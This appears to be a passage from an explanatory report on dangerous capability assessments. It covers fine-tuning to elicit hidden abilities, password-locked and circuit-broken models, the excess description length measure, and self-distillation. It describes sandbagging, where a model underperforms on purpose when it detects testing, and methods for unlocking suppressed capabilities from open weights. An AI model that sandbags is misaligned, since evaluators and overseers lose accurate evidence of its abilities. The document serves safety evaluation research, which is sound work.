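# Synthetic and Distilled Training Data in Dangerous Capability Assessments

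## Why do assessors fine-tune a model to find out what it could be made to do?

A dangerous capability assessment is a set of tests of whether an AI model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside auditors run them too. Most of the models are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and operate other software. The model being tested is the *target model*, and the person or group that assessors imagine adapting it for harm is the *adversary*.

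Developers use the result to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets capability thresholds and matches each with protections. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models past that threshold, Anthropic plans filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls and tighter security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under earlier versions of the policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put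 adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, also traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to frameworks of this kind. An assessment that underestimates a model's capabilities can therefore leave a dangerous model without the protections it needs, while an overestimate can keep a harmless model from people who would have used it.

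### What a prompt can miss

The easiest way to test a model is to give it a set of questions or tasks and grade its answers. A low grade may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it can also have other causes. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests. The wording of the prompt may have made the answers worse. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. The model may also perform below its ability because it has detected that it is being tested, a behaviour that researchers call sandbagging.

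Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would then account for a good score. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since assessors may not have found the right prompt yet.

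Assessors use methods called *elicitation* to search harder for what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists several: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and software that guides the model through repeated revisions. The choice of methods matters so much that, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation used.

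None of these techniques change the model itself, but an adversary may. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their own definition of possessing a capability covers what someone could get out of a model by prompting, but leaves out what someone could easily bring out by training it a little more.

### Who can train the model further

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, set during its training. Anyone with a copy can change them by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further after it is finished. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that these open-weight models spread powerful tools widely, but nobody can contain them after release, and others can fine-tune them to get past the built-in safeguards.

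Outsiders can fine-tune a model if its weights are published. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two other routes: private weights can be stolen or leaked, and the developer can sell fine-tuning as a service, where customers upload examples and the developer's servers do the training. In each case the risk comes from what the paper calls dormant capabilities, which the model learned from its original training text and later safety training suppressed. A small amount of new training can bring them back, so auditors can also use fine-tuning to search for them. Auditors need more access for this than sending prompts and reading replies, but they don't need to take away a copy of the weights if they can run training on the developer's machines.

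The case for fine-tuning a model during assessment is hard to dispute when its weights are open. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with two open-weight models, accepts that a rigorous assessment should test a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Official guidance also supports the practice. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, commits companies that sign it to minimising the risk of under-elicitation. It lists fine-tuning among the elicitation methods and requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends that evaluators maximise performance through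 fine-tuning or other means and allow for any gap between their own resources and those of a real threat actor.

Matching the adversary is fairly hard in practice. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing power. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model also needs training data, and the code's passage on elicitation does not specify how much assessors should assume that person has.

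### What the training consists of

Two methods of fine-tuning matter here, and they require different things from the trainer. Repairing faulty code is a good example for both because it is harmless and the results are easy to picture.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate *demonstrations*, which are examples of the task done well. For code repair, a demonstration is a broken function paired with a programmer's corrected version. Training adjusts the weights so that the model, given the broken function, is more likely to reply with the programmer's correction. After a few hundred such pairs, the model may be able to repair functions that were not among them, but it may also fail to generalise or need more demonstrations than anyone has.

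*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, if the model proposes twenty fixes for a function and three work, the update makes it more likely to produce fixes like those three. If none work, training has no successful fix to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues list this failure to explore good behaviour among the reasons fine-tuning can miss an ability that a model has.

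The *verifier* that does the scoring can be anything that judges whether an output is correct. For code, it can be a test suite that runs the repaired function and compares the results with the expected ones. It can also be another model or a person.

Models, as well as people, can produce demonstrations. In *distillation*, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). For example, a strong coding model might repair ten thousand functions, and a weaker one then trains on the repairs.

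Whatever the training method, a better score afterwards can mean either of two things. An *elicited capability* is one that the model already had and that training only brought out. For example, a model that saw many bug fixes during its original training might respond to broken code by explaining the error, and a handful of demonstrations may be enough to make it supply the fix. A *taught capability* is one that the model lacked and had to learn from the training data. A model that has never seen a particular programming language, for instance, cannot repair programs in it until the examples have conveyed the language's rules. Before training, both models might fail every test. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent capability may look exactly like an absent one when judged by demonstrated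 behaviour alone.

If an assessor trains a model on ten thousand expert solutions and it then performs like an expert, its performance may mostly reflect the solutions. The result is evidence of what an adversary could do only if the adversary could have obtained those solutions.

### Why the amount of data is read as a measure of risk

Donoway and colleagues argue that this matters for safety because people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with very little data and computing power. A capability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Far more people could collect five examples to unlock a skill than five thousand expert-written ones to teach it.

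One explanation for why five examples, or even one, could do so much is that an example can settle which of several rules applies. Suppose a learner is considering $m$ possible rules, all equally likely. Its uncertainty is $\log_2 m$ bits, and an example that fits only one of the rules removes all of it. For instance, a model that can already add might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". One worked example shows which kind of answer is wanted, which is all the model needs to learn.

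Teaching has no such shortcut when a skill is made up of many separate pieces. Here Donoway and colleagues borrow the coupon collector's problem from probability theory. If a skill has $k$ pieces, and each example shows one of them at random, the expected number of examples before every piece has appeared is

$$k\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k}\right).$$

That comes to about 519 examples for 100 pieces and roughly 7,500 for 1,000 pieces. Both models are deliberately crude and are meant as illustrations of learning rather than descriptions of a real network, but they show why the two cases could differ by orders of magnitude.

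The same work proposes a way of measuring the difference, which it calls *excess description length*, or EDL. The idea is to count the bits needed to write down each correct answer using the model's own predictions. An answer that the model expected costs few bits and a surprising one costs many. For $n$ demonstrations,

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \; - \; n \cdot L_{\text{test}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cost of the $i$-th answer just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average cost of a fresh answer once training is over. What remains after the subtraction is the useful information that the model took from the data.

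Suppose, as an illustration, that the first answer takes 40 bits to encode and each later one takes 10, as does a new answer once training is over. The EDL is then 30 bits regardless of how long training lasts, so it averages 6 bits per example after five examples and 0.3 after a hundred. Donoway and colleagues treat this steady fall as the mark of elicitation. In teaching, the bits needed per answer may hardly change over the first few dozen examples and then drop as the model combines what it has learned, so the information gained per example can rise before it levels off.

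The measure has two limits. It applies to supervised fine-tuning, and extending it to reinforcement learning is left for later work. It also counts bits regardless of their source. Ten examples that only a few specialists could write may be a higher barrier than ten thousand that anyone could copy from a public website. To infer the level of risk from the amount of data, an assessor also needs a premise about who can produce the data.

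### The assumption that examples come from experts

The usual premise is that specialised examples have to come from specialists. This is plausible, because someone who writes a demonstration has to be able to do the task, and far fewer people can write out how to rescue a failed virology experiment than can fix a broken function. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns in its draft that knowledge of some risks may be closely guarded, and that AI developers may lack the expertise to assess them. The second weapons threshold in Anthropic's policy, for novel agents, rests more directly on scarcity. It describes a model that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, for example) whose expertise is currently the primary barrier. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one of OpenAI's open-weight models as an adversary might, and they note in *Estimating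 Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has.

If only experts could write the training examples, a capability that takes thousands of examples to bring out would be beyond any adversary who cannot recruit experts, even one with the weights and plenty of computing power. But there are three other possible sources of examples. The target model can write them itself, which makes them *self-generated data*. A stronger model can write them, which is distillation. Or the adversary can have a model produce many attempts and keep only those that a verifier accepts. The verifier can be a person or a system, and must be able to recognise a right answer but not necessarily produce one.

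How useful each of these is has to be tested, and the answer is likely to vary from field to field. Self-generated data also raises the question of what to count. Assessors who model a particular adversary assume a data budget, which is the number and quality of examples the adversary can get from outside. Data that they leave out of the count is *free data*. Assessors have to decide whether the target model's own outputs should count against the budget. Producing these outputs takes computing power but no expert's time, and an adversary who has the model can produce them too.

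## How much must a fine-tuned model be given from outside?

If a model already has a skill, an adversary may need only a few examples to bring it out. The number needed is difficult to measure in ordinary models, because nobody knows in advance which abilities they have but don't show. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them by fine-tuning.

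### Abilities behind a password

A *password-locked model* answers well if the prompt contains a particular phrase and badly if it doesn't. Greenblatt and colleagues built one by training a capable model on answers from a strong source, usually a specially trained model, when the prompt contained the password, and on answers from a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts without it contained a decoy phrase, so that the model would learn to respond only to the password. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model as if they didn't know the password, and compared its new score with the locked model's score when given the password.

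They locked models on four main tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in programs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The models had about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. For code and mathematics, the demonstrations came from GPT-4, a much stronger model, rather than from human experts.

On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a whole written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise. With four options, a letter carries at most two bits on average, while a page of working code also shows the model what kind of answer to give, in what style, and how carefully.

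The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities in 2024 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test.

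Correct demonstrations can still fall short if the model can't imitate them well. On the task of explaining faulty programs, training the locked model on reference explanations never raised its score to the level it reached with the password. Training it on samples from the strong model that had supplied its good answers came very close to that level. The two models came from the same original model, so these samples were easy to imitate.

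The demonstrations also didn't have to cover the whole field. Training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics usually unlocked the others too, even when each branch had its own password, although the results varied more on the exam questions. An adversary might therefore recover part of a dangerous ability by training on examples from a harmless neighbouring subject. The password locks may partly explain this transfer, since a lock acts like a single switch for many subjects, and an ability that is weak for ordinary reasons may have no such switch.

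### When someone can judge answers but not write them

Greenblatt and colleagues also considered the case where nobody has good demonstrations but correct answers can be told from incorrect ones. Their simplest method was *expert iteration*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the locked model made one attempt at each of 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the 64 best attempts. Fifty rounds produced 32,000 attempts, each marked right or wrong.

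Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faulty programs. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a one-billion-parameter model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct attempts to reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to produce random text, there were no correct attempts to reinforce. A few demonstrations of middling quality often helped a lot, because they raised the rate of correct attempts and reinforcement learning could then recover the remaining performance in fewer steps.

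These results probably make elicitation look easier than it would be for an ability that no one has hidden deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained most of the models to do the tasks well, so the good behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover. The weak model had also been trained to imitate the strong one, and the occasional correct answer gave reinforcement learning something to reinforce, which might not happen with an ability that no one had hidden. In a toy task with very small networks, models that had the lock from the beginning of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, though the amount was still small.

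### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant kind of model with *circuit-breaking*, a training method that disrupts the model's internal activity. In this case, the disruption occurs whenever the password is missing. Prompting could still recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code. They recommend fine-tuning wherever assessors can do it, and their results suggest that combining it with other techniques helps.

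Two studies from 2026 complicate this advice. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy. But it recovered at most 19% on a circuit-broken model that they built themselves, even though that model still answered almost perfectly with the password. A poor score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

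In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from fine-tuning, even on plain password locks. They fine-tuned two of the models from *The Elicitation Game* on a small number of correct demonstrations. Average accuracy over five runs was 28% for one model, with enormous variation between runs, and 18% for the other. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, gave 58% and 51%. The small number of demonstrations is a likely reason for the weak fine-tuning results, since Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions like these. For an assessor with only a handful of examples, one fine-tuning run on such questions is weak evidence.

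Le and colleagues also found that a small change can unlock a locked model. Their method, *grafting*, leaves the weights unchanged. As the model runs, it overwrites one number at each of five layers with the value that number takes when the model answers honestly. On the two models where they tried it, two honest runs and two dishonest ones were enough to work out the settings and recover 97% of the difference between the locked and unlocked models. Settings derived from school science questions also brought out hidden answers about hazardous biology.

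Someone still has to obtain the honest runs, and here that required knowing the password, which is a tiny amount of information. When Le and colleagues tried to do without it, they recovered only about 28% on the hazardous questions.

### Counting bits instead of examples

The contrast between exam questions and code shows that the number of examples is a crude measure of what a model receives. Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL), which is measured in bits instead. In their explanation, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, and she wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as her.

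1. Alice encodes the first answer using the current model's predictions and sends it to Bob. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10.
2. Both of them train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical.
3. They repeat this for every answer and add up the costs.
4. When training is finished, they measure the average cost of a new answer and subtract it once for each of the $n$ examples.

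The result is the EDL. Alice never has to send the weights themselves, because Bob can reproduce them from the answers.

If the answers are random, the model may memorise all of them, but it will be no better at predicting the next one. Each answer therefore takes as many bits to encode during training as a new one does afterwards, and the EDL is zero in expectation however long training lasts.

If a learner is choosing between eight rules that each give a different answer to the first question, the first correct answer takes 3 bits to encode and later ones take none, so the EDL stays at 3 bits.

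A yes-or-no answer can also provide 3 bits, if only one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and "yes" is correct. Donoway and colleagues put the limit for such an answer at 1 bit. That limit holds for the average over the possible answers, but an unlikely answer can exceed it.

The coupon-collector model of teaching gives a different result. If a skill has $K$ pieces and an unfamiliar piece costs $\Delta$ bits more than a familiar one, the expected EDL after $n$ examples is approximately

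$$\Delta\left[K\left(1-e^{-n/K}\right) - n\,e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The first term is the extra bits needed for all the pieces the learner has met so far. The second term subtracts the bits it will still need for new questions, since $e^{-n/K}$ is the share of pieces it hasn't met. With 100 pieces of 10 bits each, the two models give the following results.

| Examples so far | EDL per example, one rule out of eight | EDL per example, 100 pieces |
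|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 10 | 0.3 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 0.03 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 179 | 0.02 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 1.0 bits |

The value of an average example falls from the start in the first case, but in the second it doesn't peak until the learner has seen about 83% of the pieces. The totals also differ, with 3 bits in one case and 1,000 in the other.

Real training data can obscure this pattern. A model that lacks a skill may still quickly learn that every answer should begin with "The answer is", and the resulting early drop can resemble elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

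### How little is enough in practice

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large part of the best performance a model could reach. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. None of these tasks is dangerous in itself, so the numbers may not carry over to a field such as virology, but the gap between unlocking and teaching held across several model families and sizes.

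An experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe ahead of full publication gives some evidence that earlier training causes the difference. They taught a model a component skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how much information it needed for a task that used that skill. Teaching the skill first cut the requirement by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the task began to behave like elicitation. The barrier an adversary faces therefore depends on what the developer's training has already covered, and an adversary who has to teach a skill to one model may only need to elicit it from its successor.

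*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the same thing by limiting how many of the model's weights training could change, rather than limiting the data. The weights were chosen at random. Changing 10 to 100 of them could recover up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The recovered share followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trainable weights grew.

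If each weight is 32 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. Whatever the training added to the model had to fit in that space, so most of the skill must have been there already. We can't infer from this how many examples the training needed, because finding the right values for even a few weights may still require a lot of data.

To save money, many people fine-tune with *LoRA*, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Donoway and colleagues found that LoRA begins to fall behind full fine-tuning when the information the added weights must absorb reaches about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight in elicitation, and more than 1 bit in teaching. An assessor who trains too few added weights could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability.

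### Why plain samples add nothing on average

If a few bits can be enough, could the model provide them itself? The derivation below is original and uses standard formulas. It is not a finding of the papers above.

Suppose that an adversary asks the target model a question $x$, takes whatever it answers, and fine-tunes it on that answer. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the usual formula for supervised fine-tuning, in which each training step moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes the demonstrated answer more likely. If the answers come from the model's own unmodified distribution, the average direction is

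$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so pushing some up must push others down. These pushes cancel out exactly when averaged over the model's own samples.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and training can only change the log-odds of the correct answer. Training on a correct sample raises the log-odds by 0.3 (times the step size), and training on an incorrect one lowers them by 0.7. If the samples come from the model itself, 70% of them are correct on average, so the average change is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$. In general, if a share $q$ of the training answers is correct and the model is correct with probability $p$, the average change is $q - p$. Training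 therefore moves the model towards its training data, and data that matches the model doesn't change it on average.

Reinforcement learning gives the same result when every answer gets the same reward. Its standard formula multiplies each direction by the reward for that answer, so the sum is again zero. Training on unfiltered samples is therefore like reinforcement learning that rewards every answer equally.

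The argument is exact only for the average first step. Any real batch is finite, so chance will move the weights, but in no consistent direction. If the adversary keeps training on the same large set of samples, later steps tend to pull the model back towards its starting point, because no other model can predict those samples better than the one that produced them. Optimisers that rescale each step can add some drift, but this drift doesn't favour correct answers. In terms of EDL, plain samples are like random labels because they contain nothing for this model to learn.

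One result from Greenblatt and colleagues seems to conflict with this. As a check, they fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model that these models already imitated, and correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. But the locked models were only approximate copies of the weak model, so the training updates from its answers would not necessarily cancel out. Training also repeated a few samples many times, going far beyond a first step. The effect was strongest when training ran four times as long as it did with good demonstrations. The locks may also simply have been fragile.

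A systematic gain therefore requires training answers that differ from the model's ordinary ones. There are four ways to produce them.

The adversary can change how the model samples. For example, lowering the temperature, a common sampling setting, makes likely answers even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the model that was correct 70% of the time is correct in about 84% of its samples, so the average push is $0.84 - 0.70 = 0.14$ in the right direction. This needs no outside knowledge, and simple self-distillation relies on this kind of change. But if the model had been correct only 30% of the time, the same setting would have pushed it towards the wrong answer.

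The adversary can also add context, such as a textbook page, a few worked examples or a password, collect the model's answers, and then train the model to give those answers without the context. How much this takes from outside depends on the context, since a general instruction to work carefully requires no specialist knowledge, while a specialist's laboratory notes would have to be obtained. The adversary can instead take the answers from a different model, in which case $q$ is that model's accuracy. Finally, the adversary can filter the samples.

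### The bits that a filter supplies

A filter changes the training data by removing the answers it rejects. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) shows that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers approximates reinforcement learning with correctness as the reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the target of such training more generally, as the model's original distribution reweighted by the rewards. If the filter only accepts or rejects answers, we can use this description to calculate how far the distribution moves, though the derivation is again our own.

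Suppose that the filter is exact and accepts a share $P$ of the samples. An accepted answer that had probability $p(y)$ now has probability $q(y) = p(y)/P$, and every rejected answer has probability zero. The usual measure of the distance between the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{accepted}} q(y)\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = \log_2\frac{1}{P} = -\log_2 P.$$

Each accepted example supplies 3 bits if the filter accepts one sample in eight, and 6.6 bits if it accepts 1%. If the filter accepts everything, $P$ is 1 and it supplies no bits, which agrees with the zero average above.

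As in the example of the eight rules, an acceptance with a probability of 1/8 is worth 3 bits, no matter who or what gives it. This also limits EDL, because $n$ accepted examples can contribute at most $n \log_2(1/P)$ bits on average, as long as training never makes the model's predictions worse than they were at the start. Ten examples from a filter that accepts one in eight could supply up to 30 bits, which would be plenty if the model only has to learn which of its existing skills to use.

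The formula applies to each question separately. If the model always answers a question correctly, $P$ is 1 and the accepted answers to that question supply no bits. A large set of correct answers may therefore supply few bits if most of the questions were easy for the model.

The number of bits also measures only how far the distribution moves, not whether the move is useful. A filter that accepted answers by the length of their first word could have a $P$ of 1/8 and would supply 3 bits per example too, all of them useless. The precision of a correctness filter matters because, if it sometimes accepts wrong answers, some of its bits push the model towards those mistakes.

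The model needs $2^b$ attempts on average to produce one accepted example worth $b$ bits, and a person or an automatic test has to judge every attempt. In the teaching model above, an unfamiliar piece of knowledge took 10 bits. If a familiar piece takes almost none, the model produces an unfamiliar one correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. Collecting all 100 pieces would take about 100,000 attempts, which is a lot of work for a human judge but little for an automatic test. At 30 bits per piece, a single success would take about a billion attempts. An expert who writes a demonstration does the same amount of work however unlikely the model is to produce the answer.

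## What can a model gain from its own outputs when nothing outside checks them?

Suppose an adversary has the target model and a list of tasks, but no worked answers, no stronger model and no way to check answers. Training on the model's ordinary samples produces updates that cancel out on average, so the adversary has to make the training data differ from those samples using only the model. Researchers have done this by sampling under unusual settings and by having the model judge which answers to keep. Both methods have raised scores on programming, mathematics or logic puzzles, in a few cases by ten points or more.

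### Training on unchecked code

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple tried the first approach, which they call *simple self-distillation*, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They had a model write one solution to each of 10,168 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They threw out empty responses and one-line stubs but never ran the code or compared it with a correct answer.

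The gain depended on the sampling settings. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from candidates with different probabilities. A high temperature makes those probabilities more even, and *truncation* removes the unlikely candidates. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open-weight model, Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.6, more than twice the recommended 0.7. They kept only the 20 most likely tokens and, among those, only the top tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. The training data therefore varied more than usual among likely tokens but excluded unlikely ones.

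On LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of 131 programming problems from early 2025, the model solved 55.3% of problems on a single attempt after training, up from 42.4%. On the hard problems, the score rose from 18.3% to 33.6%. The chance that at least one of five attempts at a hard problem was correct rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model had not just settled on one solution and repeated it.

Five other models gained less. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved by 7.5 points, GPT-OSS-20B by 5.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 3.5. Two Qwen models that reason at length before answering improved by 3.3 and 2.1 points, and a 2.1-point gain is fewer than three problems on this test. The largest gain seems fairly reliable, because the model that made it also improved from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older set of 374 problems.

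Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the temperature, which an adversary could do without any training, gives the same benefit. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the settings they tried, and the trained model beat the best of these by 11.8 points. For the two reasoning models, the advantage was only 2.2 and 1.1 points.

### Why one setting doesn't suit every token

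Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one token is right, such as the name of a variable that the program has already defined. At a *fork*, several tokens could lead to a working program, such as the first word of a loop or of a recursive function. A low temperature reduces mistakes at locks, but it also makes the model take the same path at nearly every fork. A high temperature has the opposite effects.

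A sampling setting applies the same rule to every token, so it has to be a compromise, whereas training can change the probabilities differently in different contexts. When truncation removes the unlikely tokens, one or two candidates remain at some positions (locks) and several remain at others (forks). A model trained on the resulting samples makes fewer mistakes at locks, so it can be sampled at a higher temperature to explore more at forks.

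They illustrated this with a toy problem in which the model had to get past a fork and three locks to succeed. Training raised the probability of the correct token at each lock from 75% to about 95%. The best achievable success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that achieved it rose from 0.64 to 2.09.

A stress test used training data sampled at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. The model trained on this data still reached 48.1%. Correct programs can't have been the main source of that gain. The score is a little less striking than it looks, because it was the best of 100 combinations of training length and sampling temperature, 62 of which beat the original model. The theory also doesn't fully explain the result. Without truncation, a model that fitted its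 samples perfectly would behave like the original at a different temperature, and no temperature tested took the original above 43.5%.

If this explanation is roughly right, simple self-distillation is a form of elicitation, because the model could already write the solutions and training made it less likely to make mistakes in them. Whether the method would work on tasks such as laboratory planning depends on whether the model's errors there are also occasional slips, which this work did not test. Self-distillation can also lower performance outside the training subject. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, often because the model ended its answer with a block of code instead of a number.

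Some other methods that are also called self-distillation need outside information. One copy of the model sees a correct answer or feedback such as an error message, and a second copy learns to imitate the first. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, tested one such method on programming problems that were not in the training data. The scores of three models fell by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

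### Labels that agree with one another

An adversary who can't tell good answers from bad ones may want the model to do the judging. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a way to train a model as a judge without any human labels. Their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, takes a set of statements, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for true-or-false labels that fit together. It gives each complete set of labels $D$ a score:

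$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label $y_i$ for statement $x_i$ after seeing all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the search could label every statement "true", and the labels would be perfectly predictable but wouldn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

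Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives eight examples random labels.
2. It picks another example and has the model predict its label, with the existing labelled examples in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it changes the pair to whichever consistent combination scores best.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

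Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels. These models judged mathematics solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. The same comparison for spotting common misconceptions was 90.9% to 92.0%. The models chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies with 68.0% accuracy, ahead of the 65.5% for models trained on labels from paid human annotators. The original models had scored close to chance on most of these tasks when prompted without examples.

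The accuracy of the labels alone does not explain how well these models learn from them. Wen and colleagues made other sets of labels with the same accuracy but with the errors placed at random, and these worked substantially worse. They also used a version of the method to train a judge from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, and used that judge to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with a judge that had learned from Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

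*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such results. If the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability to a set of answers, its predictions can be used to encode that set in few bits. Searching for coherent answers therefore favours simple rules that the model has already learned over complicated ones that happen to fit a few examples. This works well when the simplest rule in the model is also the right one.

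Without outside checks, a model may learn to judge something other than accuracy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, including one that produces labels by repeated prompting. When the task was to sort political statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning. Performance also fell when almost all the training examples had the same correct label, or when some had no definite answer, and no method handled any of these problems reliably. In a specialised field, the model might similarly judge whether an answer sounds like a textbook rather than whether it is correct, and an adversary without any labels would find this hard to notice.

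### When the model marks its own solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used the model's judgment more directly. In their main setting, the model writes eight solutions to each question and checks each solution in three ways. It first guesses the question from the solution alone and compares its guess with the real question, which catches solutions that answer a different question. It then looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic, and finally judges whether the solution is complete and correct. The model runs each check five times and rejects a solution if any run gives a negative verdict. Training uses the first passing solution to each question.

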